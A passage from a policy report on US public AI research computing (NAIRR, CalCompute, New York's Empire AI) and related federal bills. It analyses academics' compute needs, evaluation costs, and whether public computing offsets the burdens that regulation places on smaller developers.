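AI Now and Data & Society also questioned whether computing was academics' greatest need. They wanted the task force to count work in law, anthropology and history as AI research, and to consider spending the money on scholarships and on studies of the harm AI was doing. Many university leaders supported Li's campaign, but it didn't represent every academic who studied AI, since some, such as historians of surveillance, had little use for more GPU-hours.

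Supporters replied that the critics were wrong to reject the whole project. In an article for The Hill, a group that included Stanford academics noted that the project also faced the opposite objection, from free-market critics who wanted the government to rely entirely on private companies and give researchers credits to spend with them. Route Fifty's *Driving AI innovation through a National Research Cloud* (2021) reported that Stanford's blueprint recommended a dual investment strategy of paying for commercial cloud computing at first, so that researchers could start quickly, and testing publicly owned machines as a longer-term alternative.

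The task force similarly recommended a mix of public machines and commercial cloud services, with an independent organisation in charge and mainly federal funding. It also proposed buying new resources every two years, which addressed Etchemendy's worry about obsolete equipment. But it expected companies to sell services to the program, advise it and perhaps help fund it, so its plan reduced but did not remove the dependence on companies that critics feared.

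So far the pilot has relied on public machines more than the critics predicted. All of the first 35 projects used systems funded by NSF or the Department of Energy, and universities run most of the large GPU systems on the January 2026 list. Companies have mainly donated their services. The critics could fairly answer that they meant a much bigger program, and that the pilot may have avoided large cloud contracts only because it never received the $2.25 billion that would have paid for them. Most of the GPUs in the public machines also come from a single company, Nvidia. Sarah Myers West of AI Now was still sceptical of the pilot's goals a few months after it opened, when Marketplace interviewed her for *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024).

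Donations create a different problem because donors can stop giving. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Nvidia's cloud service were "on pause" in the program's list of resources in September 2025 and still were four months later. Researchers who had planned their work around one of these services would have had to look for another.

The sample request for OpenAI credits shows how free credits can make a team dependent on the company that provides them. After a year, the team would have no more free credits and a public service with about a million monthly users that ran on OpenAI's private model. It could pay OpenAI, rebuild the service around an open-weight model, or shut down the feature. A team that had run an open-weight model on a university's machines would also need new computing time after a year, but it could move the model to any machine that was large enough.

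CalCompute would avoid some of these difficulties by owning its machines, but this would not address the critics' broader objection that cheap access to large computers draws academics towards the kind of AI research large companies already favour.

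## Has NAIRR been used to win support for federal AI regulation?

There is no public evidence that anyone has used NAIRR to win support for federal AI regulation. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan included NAIRR in a draft bill that also contained safety rules for frontier developers, much as Wiener had combined CalCompute with safety rules in SB 1047. But neither mentioned NAIRR when they released the draft, and a separate bill to make NAIRR permanent passed a House committee unanimously three weeks later. In July Obernolte introduced the safety rules in their own bill, apparently without NAIRR.

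### The CREATE AI Act

No law requires NSF to run NAIRR, so a future director could close it. The CREATE AI Act (Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence) would write the program into law. Eshoo introduced the first version in the House in 2023, and Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, promoted it in the Senate.

Committees in both chambers approved that version. Axios (2024) reported that the House Science Committee advanced it on 11 September 2024 along with eight other AI bills, while Newsom was still deciding whether to sign SB 1047. But Congress never passed the CREATE AI Act, which lapsed at the end of the session.

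Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, reintroduced the CREATE AI Act in March 2025 as H.R. 2385. The Computing Research Association, which represents university computing departments among others, warned in *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) that the bill faced new political obstacles, particularly from the Trump administration. The bill then waited fifteen months for a committee vote. By early September 2026 it had 26 Democratic and nine Republican sponsors, according to LegiScan's *US HB2385*.

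On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0. It voted separately on each of nine other AI bills at the same meeting, so members could support NAIRR without accepting another measure.

The committee replaced the bill's text with the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026). Under the new text, NSF must establish NAIRR only if its director decides that the pilot is successful, and the director has no deadline for deciding. NSF could then choose a nongovernmental organisation to run the program, and could charge users fees as long as it kept a free tier. The condition may not matter much in practice, because NSF has already extended the pilot and chosen San Diego to run its successor without waiting for the bill.

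The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026), S. 4441, is firmer. It would require NSF to establish NAIRR within a year, regardless of the director's view of the pilot, and to set up an office to oversee it. The office could spend any fees it collected without asking Congress for permission. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced the bill on 29 April 2026 with Heinrich, Republican Mike Rounds and Democrat Cory Booker. By June, Republican Jon Husted and Democrat Chuck Schumer had joined them, according to BillTrack50.

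Neither the committee's text nor the Senate bill authorises a specific sum for NAIRR. If they did, Congress would still have to appropriate the money, but supporters could ask for the authorised amount. Without one, NSF would have to fund NAIRR from a budget that also pays for research grants.

At the June meeting, Obernolte proposed raising the authorised funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates AI models, to $100 million, but he withdrew the amendment. No member formally proposed money for NAIRR. The House Science Committee lists only two amendments to the CREATE AI Act: the new text, and a requirement from Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, that NAIRR's resources be interoperable.

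Senator Martin Heinrich had also included $30 million for NAIRR in a Senate spending bill for fiscal year 2025, according to his office's *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access*. That was about 7 per cent of the yearly average in the task force's plan, and including it in a Senate bill did not guarantee that NSF received the money.

### Who supported the separate bills, and why

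The four senators gave different reasons for S. 4441. Young wanted to keep China from taking the lead in AI. Rounds said it would help universities in South Dakota and serve the goals of President Trump's AI Action Plan. Booker said the cost of research had pushed too many researchers "to the sidelines", and that a few large companies should not shape the field alone. Li made a similar point about universities' lack of computing power, but Booker was talking about the market, and he did not offer NAIRR as compensation for the cost of new rules.

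Heinrich came closest to linking NAIRR with regulation. He said that wider access to research tools should come with safeguards against AI's potential harms, and SB 1047's findings pair access with safeguards in a similar way. But his bill puts no duties on AI developers, so NAIRR could not have helped win support for such duties.

The safety case for NAIRR has also become less prominent in the legislation. Heinrich's office lists four goals for the program, including supporting the testing and evaluation of AI systems. S. 4441 itself lists only two, advancing research and developing the workforce's AI skills, although NAIRR would still have to offer "testbeds", or facilities for testing AI. The office may have carried its list over from an earlier version.

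Universities are less visible among the supporters of these bills than they were in 2020, when 22 presidents and provosts backed Li and Etchemendy's letter. Heinrich's office names six supporters, and the only university among them is Indiana University, in Young's home state. The others are the AI Policy Network, the nonprofit SeedAI, the technology services company Cognizant, and two trade associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists SeedAI, the Information Technology Industry Council and IEEE-USA, which represents American engineers, as supporters of the House bill.

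Such short lists are limited evidence, because sponsors choose which supporters to name and universities often lobby through associations or in private meetings. But the lists show that technology companies' trade associations were comfortable with a public program that its supporters describe as a counterweight to large technology companies. Some of those companies already supply NAIRR and could sell more to it, as AI Now and Data & Society had predicted.

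Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also works on AI safety policy, endorsed the CREATE AI Act when Obernolte and Beyer introduced it. In *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee*, MacKenzie reports that the group's president, Brad Carson, argued that the bill would speed up innovation, strengthen the workforce and let more Americans help shape AI. Carson did not present the bill as a step towards regulation or as something to trade for regulation.

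We can't infer from these endorsements what the supporters thought of frontier AI rules, because the bills contain none. To find out whether academics would accept regulation in return for computing power, we would need their reactions to a bill that included both.

### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released such a bill for comment on 4 June 2026, before formally introducing it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a 269-page discussion draft with four titles, covering frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation.

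The first title applies to companies with more than $50 million in yearly revenue that train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Those with more than $500 million in revenue have the heaviest duties. Licensed outside auditors would check whether developers complied with the rules and whether their plans for managing catastrophic risk were adequate. A large developer that broke the audit rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million per day of violation. The draft is stricter than SB 53 in this respect, since SB 53 does not require outside audits.

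In what amounts to a trade, states would lose some of their power to regulate AI. Section 121 would bar them from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. They could still apply general laws, hear common-law claims, and regulate models at or after deployment. The parts of SB 53 that apply before a model's release would therefore be at risk, while duties that begin at release would be more likely to survive. CalCompute would be safe, because planning a computing cluster doesn't regulate AI development.

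NAIRR appears near the end, in section 423, between a program of research challenges and a section on liquid cooling for data centres. The section goes further than the text the science committee approved later that month. It would require NSF to establish NAIRR within a year. A steering group led by the head of the White House science office would help oversee NAIRR's operating plan and budget, and a nongovernmental organisation would run it, much as the task force had proposed. NAIRR would have to include cloud computing and machines on its own sites, and could not rely on a single cloud company.

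Section 423 would also open NAIRR to more startups. Any private company less than seven years old with fewer than 500 employees could qualify. The two CREATE AI texts generally admit small businesses only if they have received federal funding.

The section would require NAIRR's managers to give "a significant percentage" of its computing power each year to projects on the safety and security of AI, or on other topics in the public interest. These projects would get priority if researchers asked for more computing power than NAIRR had. This gives Congress a policy reason for putting NAIRR in a safety bill, since researchers with enough computing power can check companies' claims about their models. But most university researchers could claim that their work is in the public interest, so the priority for safety may be weaker than it looks. The CREATE AI texts have no such priority.

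Section 423 authorises no sum either. It would let federal agencies contribute money, and let NAIRR charge fees and accept cash, services and property from private companies. The donors could include the developers that the first title would regulate. The Future of Life Institute had objected to a similar donation clause in SB 1047. The risk seems smaller here because NAIRR's managers would not enforce the rules, but those developers would still be supporting a program whose researchers might test the developers' models.

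The draft also contains a clause of the kind that worried SB 1047's academic critics. It lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change significant enough to call for an assessment of catastrophic risk. Developers could still publish weights, but some might decide not to because of the extra work.

### Looking for a bargain

*Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) includes statements of support from Obernolte, Trahan and the four other House members who released the draft with them. Trahan talked about workers and accountability for the most powerful systems. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, wanted to avoid "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, mentioned securing more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.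 None of the statements mentioned NAIRR or computing power for universities.

Obernolte and Trahan also wrote an article to accompany the draft. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, lists uniform rules and overriding state laws first among the reasons they gave. The plan to override state laws was also the most contentious part of the draft, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan had already faced significant pushback over it.

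Any bargain in the draft is more likely to be between federal safety rules and limits on state ones. Supporters of strong regulation would get national audits in exchange for giving opponents of state regulation relief from it. The text gives some support to this reading, because the sections on audits and state laws would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, while Section 423 has no expiry date. This is an inference from the text, and neither author has described it as a trade.

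LegiScan lists only two of the six members, Obernolte and Franklin, as sponsors of the CREATE AI Act. This is weak evidence, because members of Congress don't sponsor every bill they like. But if Obernolte had added NAIRR to attract Trahan, we might expect her to have sponsored the CREATE AI Act, which had been open to sponsors for more than a year.

Scott Peters, a California Democrat, signed the August 2024 letter telling Newsom that he would support a veto of SB 1047. Less than two years later, he backed a draft with frontier AI rules and public computing. It is more likely that he backed the draft because its rules are national than because of NAIRR. SB 1047 had offered public computing too, and he called the new draft "an encouraging first step" without mentioning NAIRR. Lofgren, who signed the same letter, had said she preferred national rules to state ones.

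Outside reactions also give little support to the idea of a bargain. In *The Great American AI Act* (2026), UIDP, a group that brings universities and companies together, called the draft a "catch-all" of regulation and research investment. That describes its contents fairly, though "investment" overstates the NAIRR section, which provides no money. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. No university or scientific society is known to have offered to accept the frontier rules in exchange for NAIRR, and no critic is known to have accused the sponsors of buying academic support.

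### Why NAIRR was in the package

Obernolte had already put NAIRR into a package with no frontier AI rules. In April 2026, he and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, H.R. 8516. It combines more than 20 bipartisan proposals to carry out recommendations from a House AI task force that the two had led. The Office of Representative Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026) includes wider access to "shared research resources" in a long list with deepfakes, small businesses and AI education.

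The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) gives NAIRR two sections, one for the permanent program and one for the pilot. Its table of contents lists no section that would override state AI laws, and its standards center would have no power to regulate. UIDP traces the Great American AI Act to the same task force. So Obernolte probably included NAIRR in the June draft because he was collecting existing AI proposals, not because he needed to offset the safety rules.

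He then took the safety rules out of the larger package and introduced them on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with Franklin, Trahan and three other original cosponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the Great American AI Act. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) lists its main parts as published information about models, risk plans, audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, and does not include NAIRR among them.

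NAIRR was dropped while the sponsors were trying to turn a discussion draft into a bill that could pass. That would have been a strange time to drop it if it had been winning votes for the safety rules. By August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who had backed the June draft, was pressing for a committee vote in September. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that he wanted to add rules on containing AI systems after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models.

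One reason to split the package is procedural. The House sent H.R. 8516 to seven committees because each was responsible for part of it, but sent the CREATE AI Act to only one. A long bill may attract more supporters, but it also gives more committees a chance to delay it.

| Bill in the 2025–26 Congress | Makes NAIRR permanent? | Sets rules for frontier developers? | Overrides state AI laws? | Latest known step |
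|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREATE AI Act, H.R. 2385 | Yes, if NSF judges the pilot successful | No | No | House committee approved it, June 2026 |
| CREATE AI Act, S. 4441 | Yes | No | No | Sent to a Senate committee, April 2026 |
| American Leadership in AI Act, H.R. 8516 | Yes | No | No | Sent to seven House committees, April 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes, for three years | Published as a draft, June 2026 |
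| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Apparently not | Yes | Seeks uniform national rules | Introduced in the House, July 2026 |

Including NAIRR in a larger package may help NAIRR pass more than it helps the package. Committees have approved NAIRR with little opposition in two successive Congresses, but it has not received a final vote. Its supporters therefore have a reason to attach it to any AI bill that looks likely to pass. A legislator who wanted to use NAIRR to win votes for another bill would have more difficulty, since members who like NAIRR can vote for it separately without conceding anything.

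Neither approach had worked by autumn 2026. *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*, from the mechanical engineering society ASME, expected the Senate Commerce Committee to take up S. 4441 within weeks, but in June AIP's *CREATE AI Act of 2026* listed no action since the bill's introduction. In early September, LegiScan's latest entry for the House version was the June committee vote. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Republican senators also blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills that month, while leading AI executives signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters of NAIRR would then have to introduce theirs for a third time.

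## How much computing do academics need, and would these programs supply it?

Most published AI projects use eight GPUs or fewer, and a shared cluster the size of the NAIRR Pilot can supply that to hundreds of teams. Such a cluster can't train a frontier model in a reasonable time. It also can't run the closed commercial models that safety researchers often want to test, because the companies don't release the weights. New York has put substantial money into a university cluster, but like the NAIRR Pilot, it can offer each project only a few chips.

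### What researchers have

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024 about the hardware they could use for a single project. Respondents could typically use four GPUs for a few days at a time. Better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or eight to 16 for days. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines at three out of five or lower, and some complained of waiting two or three days for a GPU.

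Most of the academics (85%) had no budget for cloud computing. Price is a good reason not to rent, since a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to own, while reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000.

The sample was small, and the researchers recruited participants by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. But *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) had already found a similar pattern. In that survey, 62% of the language researchers who gave a number had fewer than eight GPUs, while 15 people out of 229 had about 86% of all the GPUs. A whole campus typically shares a few hundred data-center GPUs, according to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of an NSF workshop.

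Studies of published papers cover far more projects. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 papers from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024, all on the large general-purpose models behind tools like ChatGPT. Only about one paper in six gave a GPU count. The median was four GPUs, but a few projects used very large clusters, which raised the mean to 46. When Hao and colleagues asked authors about their computing, 46% said they had used more GPUs than their paper reported, often for experiments they left out.

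*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) has the newest data, which run to 2025. It extracted GPU details from 13,921 papers at three language-processing conferences. Among the 2025 papers that gave a count, 36% used one or two GPUs and only 12% used nine or more. The peak speed of the median paper's hardware rose from about 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, equal to that of four A100s. Researchers have therefore gained far more from newer chips than from larger clusters.

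Published papers are a biased measure of need because they leave out experiments that researchers lacked the computing to run. These two studies also include papers from companies, which tend to use more hardware. The studies are therefore better evidence of how much computing a project can manage with than of what academics would do if they had more.

### Computing or people?

Researchers at CSET, the Georgetown center that estimated the pilot's capacity, asked whether computing was the main thing holding AI researchers back. For *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) surveyed people in the United States who had published at leading AI venues or worked on AI in industry. They received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, mostly from academics.

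Asked about their most significant recent project, 90% of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, against 52% for large amounts of compute. A question about budgets is more informative, because almost anyone would say that talent mattered. If the budget for their current project doubled, 52% said they would first hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy computing. Respondents also rejected and abandoned projects for lack of data or people more often than for lack of compute.

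Academics reported about as many GPU-hours for their most compute-intensive project as industry researchers did. But GPU-hours count an hour on an old chip the same as an hour on a new one, so the similar totals could hide a large difference in actual computing. Academics were more likely to report that their needs had grown faster than their access.

There are two reasons not to apply these results directly to 2026. First, most of the responses date from mid-2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. At the conferences Hao and colleagues studied, the share of accepted papers on foundation models, such as large language models, rose from 2% in 2022 to 35% in 2024. Second, researchers adapt their work to the computing they have. One of CSET's respondents wrote of "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Someone who did that years ago may not regard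 computing as a constraint, even though it has shaped their whole research agenda.

Still, later evidence also suggests that more hardware alone doesn't add much influence. Chen and colleagues found that the fifth of papers with the most GPU power accounted for at least 84% of the total reported GPU power each year from 2020 to 2023, but at most 32% of the citations. After allowing for differences such as topic and year, ten times as much GPU power was associated with a citation ranking about 3.5 percentile points higher. Some of that difference may be because well-equipped laboratories also have well-known authors.

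When Gelles and colleagues asked which kinds of government help would be useful, 325 people chose grants and 268 chose computing. Grants have since become harder to get. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that NSF made about 20% fewer new awards in fiscal year 2025 and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%. A public cluster can't make up for the lost grants, because researchers can't use computing time to pay graduate students.

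A public cluster may also mostly help people who are already well supplied. In the CSET survey, the heaviest users of computing were the most worried about not having enough, and Gelles and colleagues warned that these users would be the most motivated to claim any new public supply. Allen and Taufer's figures give this some support. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-active universities made up about 71% of the users of national academic computing and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Those years come before the NAIRR Pilot, which may have a different mix of users. CSET's own report on the survey recommended combining public computing with policies to train and attract researchers, rather than abandoning it.

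### What each kind of research needs

Academic AI research includes work with very different hardware needs. Training frontier models demands the most computing power, and universities have almost stopped trying to compete at it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 87 notable models from industry in 2025, five from collaborations between companies and universities, and one from academia alone. Companies' share of the computing power in AI supercomputers rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

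Training a small model from scratch lets a researcher change one thing, such as the data or the training method, and compare the results. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's image model CLIP. People credited much of its success to its training objective, and it took three years for more careful experiments to show that the objective mattered less than they had thought.

Khandelwal and colleagues then measured how long such training takes on university hardware. The developers of Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion weights, had used 64 GPUs for three days. Four A100s would need 41 days to repeat the training with default settings, or 18 days with well-chosen software settings. Expertise more than halved the time without new hardware, which helps explain why so many researchers would rather hire an engineer than buy chips.

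Larger models soon become impractical for one laboratory to train. The version of Pythia with 6.9 billion weights would take 170 days on four A100s, or 32 days on eight H100s. Few departments can reserve eight H100s for a month, but teams can take turns using them on a shared cluster. Models of this size are probably where public computing makes the most difference to what academics can study.

Most academic work starts with a model that someone else trained. Of the papers that Hao and colleagues classified, 49% studied how finished models behave or how to run them, 36% adapted them with further training, and only 13% dealt with the first, most expensive stage of training. Researchers used Meta's open-weight Llama models most. Li's argument that universities depend on open weights was therefore a fair description of the field.

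Modifying or probing an open-weight model usually takes little computing time, but it can take a lot of memory at once. Llama 3.1's 405 billion weights take up about 810 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. An A100 or H100 chip typically has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a researcher needs at least eleven chips just to load the uncompressed model, and a standard machine holds eight. Compressing the weights can make the model fit, but it may change the behaviour the researcher wants to study. Connecting two machines also provides enough memory, but 41% of Khandelwal's respondents had no way to run a job across several machines at their institution. A shared cluster with fast connections can lend a team 16 chips for an afternoon, which takes little of the cluster's computing time but is more than many campuses can provide.

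### Testing models that companies keep private

Evaluations used to be the cheap part of AI research. A researcher gave a model a list of questions and graded its answers. Later work showed that a small sample of the questions often ranked models almost as well, at as little as a hundredth of the cost. Testing an AI agent is more expensive, because each task may involve dozens of steps of browsing, coding or using other software, and the researcher pays for the text the model reads and writes at every step.

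Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the company's community site, collects the costs of evaluating AI. Testing nine models once each on nine sets of tasks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000. Running a single model once on one of those sets, GAIA, cost as much as $2,829. One run is also weak evidence, since agents are unreliable. On a customer service test, one agent succeeded on 60% of tasks in a single run, but on only 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. Repeating the whole leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000.

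Prices per word have fallen, but newer tests use far more words. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the average cost of running a standard coding test had stayed roughly constant, while the cost for some models had reached thousands of dollars. In *EarlyEval* (2026), one run of a coding test with images cost over $2,200 for the most expensive of three frontier models.

A group can still do useful work for much less. *Risky-Bench* (2026) tested the safety of seven AI agents, with about 1,000 task attempts for each, using only companies' paid services and no GPUs of its own. The paper estimates the cost at $1,500, but multiplying its prices by its estimate of the text used gives about $2,400. Many research groups could still afford that. However, the paper mostly used cheaper models, and a study of the most capable ones would cost several times more.

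A public cluster can run these tests on open-weight models. It can also run tests in which an AI agent has to train a model, which require GPUs regardless of who makes the agent. But it can't run a model whose weights a company keeps private. In 2025, 45 of the 95 models that Stanford HAI tracked were available only as a paid service over the internet, including many of the most capable ones. Researchers need money or credits to test those models. This limits how much CalCompute could help with the safety testing that its supporters promised, since SB 53 requires a platform that the program owns and would leave credits optional.

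NAIRR is more flexible, since its pilot also offers credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*. Companies also give researchers some access directly. In July 2026 OpenAI offered 100,000 researchers free use of its frontier models through 2027, according to Constantin's *OpenAI gives 100,000 scientists free AI, and shows how* (2026). That could be more useful to a biologist or an economist than a place in a queue for GPUs. But researchers investigating OpenAI's models would depend on OpenAI for access.

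### How far a pilot-sized system goes

At CSET's peak estimate of 3.77 × 10^18 operations per second, a run of 10^26 operations would take the NAIRR Pilot ten months. Large training runs often manage only about 40% of peak speed, because chips spend time moving data and waiting for one another. A more realistic calculation is then:

- 3.77 × 10^18 × 0.4 ≈ 1.5 × 10^18 useful operations per second
- 10^26 ÷ (1.5 × 10^18) ≈ 6.6 × 10^7 seconds, or about 2.1 years

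To finish in three months, the pilot would have needed the equivalent of some 43,000 H100s, about eight and a half times what it had. At the $30,000 per chip that Khandelwal and colleagues assumed in 2024, the chips alone would cost about $1.3 billion, more than half of what the federal task force wanted to spend on all of NAIRR's resources over six years. Newer chips provide more computing per dollar, but the computing companies use to train notable models has also been doubling about every five months, according to Allen and Taufer.

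If 500 projects shared the same system equally, each would have 7.5 × 10^15 operations per second, or about ten H100s, year-round. That is more than twice the number of GPUs used in the median paper, and the chips are faster than most academics have. At 40% utilisation, a project could perform about 9.5 × 10^22 operations in a year, enough to train a seven-billion-parameter model on more than two trillion tokens of text. A team could retrain Pythia-1B in four days with eight H100s. Training a model at the 10^26-operation threshold would take about a thousand years with one project's share.

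The real pilot offered academics less than this. Summit, the supercomputer that supplied 87.5% of the capacity, was due to close in October 2024. It was open only to projects that could use at least a fifth of it, so the program could not have divided it among 500 small teams. CSET added up the time the program had allocated by mid-2024, which came to about 3.2 × 10^24 operations, even assuming the machines ran at peak speed. That is less than 3% of what the machines could theoretically do in a year, and about a thirtieth of one run at the threshold. The total excludes some time not yet assigned to a particular machine.

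The table repeats the calculation for other systems. Its last row is the newest machine of Empire AI, New York's university project.

| System | Peak operations per second | Time for one run of 10^26 operations | Equal share for each of 500 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR Pilot, early 2024 | 3.77 × 10^18 | 2.1 years | 10 H100s |
| The same machines without Summit | 4.7 × 10^17 | 17 years | 1.3 H100s |
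| NAIRR Pilot's main GPU systems, January 2026 | About 1.3 × 10^18 | 6 years | 3.5 H100s |
| Empire AI Beta, August 2026 | About 7 × 10^17 | 11 years | 2 H100s |

All four rows assume 40% utilisation for the training run and use CSET's implied speed for an H100. The third row counts the 1,360 H100-class chips and 900 A100s on the pilot's list as if they were all reserved for NAIRR, so it is an upper estimate for those machines. Three or four H100s per project would still be a real improvement for most of the academics in these surveys.

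### New York's Empire AI

Empire AI is the best available test of what a state can do by funding a university cluster. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the project in January 2024, four months after Wiener first proposed CalCompute. Its first system, Alpha, was running at the University at Buffalo by October, thanks to a gift from the Simons Foundation, a private funder of science. Public and private backing has since grown from $400 million to more than $500 million, according to her office's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026).

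Some of the money came through the ordinary state budget. For fiscal year 2026, Hochul proposed $90 million for equipment and facilities, and Empire AI expected another $50 million from new members and $25 million over ten years from the State University of New York. The project now has ten members, including the state and city university systems, Columbia, Cornell and New York University. Because its members are research institutions, their scientists don't have to compete with startups for computing time, as they might on CalCompute.

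So far, the hardware is modest for a project of this size. Alpha has 24 eight-chip machines, with 144 H100s and 48 slightly newer H200s in total, according to RPI's *Empire AI*. Beta, a $40 million system with 288 of Nvidia's more powerful B200s, came fully online in August 2026, though RPI had expected it in April. Much of the promised capacity doesn't exist yet, as the permanent facility, Gamma, should be complete by the end of 2027.

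Hochul's office says Beta has 11 times Alpha's capacity for training AI. UAlbany's *Empire AI Beta*, a guide for users at one of the state's campuses, puts the gain at up to seven times. Beta's 288 B200 chips have only four or five times the peak speed of Alpha's 192 chips at the standard precision for training, so the larger figures probably depend on less precise arithmetic or faster connections between chips. UAlbany also says Beta can train models with a trillion weights. It may have enough memory for that, but a full training run of about 10^26 operations would take 11 years.

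Researchers clearly want to use Empire AI. HR&Advisors' *Empire AI Impact Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's study, counted more than 130 projects and 500 researchers by December 2025, and over 300 projects were waiting for Beta when it opened. If 300 projects shared Beta equally, each would have about one B200, roughly equal to three H100s. So half a billion dollars has not yet bought New York's researchers much more computing per project than NAIRR offers, though Gamma should change that.

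It is too early to judge the research itself. Empire AI's *Who We Are* reports the number of projects and their fields, from neuroscience to climate science, but few findings. One team at Buffalo is developing adaptive speech and language therapies for children with special needs. Projects like that need reliable access to a few good chips, and it would be unfair to judge them by whether they produce a rival to ChatGPT.

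New York kept the Empire AI cluster separate from its main AI safety law, the RAISE Act, which sets rules for frontier developers. Alpha had been running for eight months when the Legislature passed the act in June 2025, and Empire AI never depended on it. However, the state budget that expanded Empire AI in 2025 also included some AI protections, according to a headline on Empire AI's news page.

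### What California campuses are doing for themselves

California's universities already run large computers without CalCompute. The San Diego Supercomputer Center has its own data center at UC San Diego, and the university has used machines there for TritonGPT, a campus AI assistant. The Supercomputer Center now also leads NAIRR's operations. This work gives the University of California experience that a new public program would need, though it doesn't amount to a statewide cluster.

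In addition to the community colleges' request for $21 million, California State University was having "initial conversations" in November 2026 with the state's other two public higher education systems about working together on AI, according to inewsource. Administrators wanted to avoid depending on one supplier, and some technology leaders at the colleges expected in-house systems to save money and keep data safer.

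These plans are mainly for in-house chatbots, which use computing differently from research. A chatbot has to answer many people quickly at busy times, while a researcher may need 16 GPUs for a whole weekend. The same GPUs could do both, but only if the campuses set aside time for research and hired people to support it.

Meanwhile, the campuses keep buying from the companies. The University of California announced another agreement with OpenAI that month, although a spokesperson told CalMatters that the purchasing terms were not final. The previous contract set a minimum price of $10 per user per month, according to a story that KQED and inewsource both ran. At that price, access for 100,000 users would cost $12 million a year, almost five times the estimated cost of planning CalCompute.

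## Can public computing offset an advantage that regulation gives large companies?

Public computing can offset such an advantage only in a loose sense. Free computing could save a university more money than compliance would cost it, but it doesn't make compliance any cheaper or give companies a reason to keep publishing model weights. A university would very rarely have had compliance costs to offset under the California bills. The best argument for CalCompute is that hardware is a much larger barrier than regulation for anyone trying to build a large model. Exemptions for research and rules on access to models would address academics' criticisms of regulation more directly, at little cost to the state.

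### The economics of entrenchment

The argument that regulation entrenches large companies starts with fixed costs. A small developer needs about as much time to read a law, write a safety plan and set up incident reporting as a developer with a hundred times its revenue, but the large developer can spread the cost over more sales. If the cost is high enough, some small developers close or never start, and customers go to the large ones instead. A large company can therefore gain from a rule even though complying costs it money. American Innovators Network's *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, a campaign page against New York's RAISE Act, makes this argument about documentation, reporting and outside review, which it calls burdens that smaller companies are "least equipped to absorb".

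Suppose a law with no size threshold costs every developer $1 million per model. The table's figures are hypothetical, but the split between chips and other costs is roughly realistic. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, puts AI chips at half to two-thirds of the cost of developing a frontier model, and research staff at another quarter to half.

| Hypothetical costs | Large company | University project | University project with free computing |
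|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $300 million | $3 million | $0 |
| Staff and other costs | $200 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Compliance | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Compliance as a share of the other costs | 0.2% | 20% | 50% |

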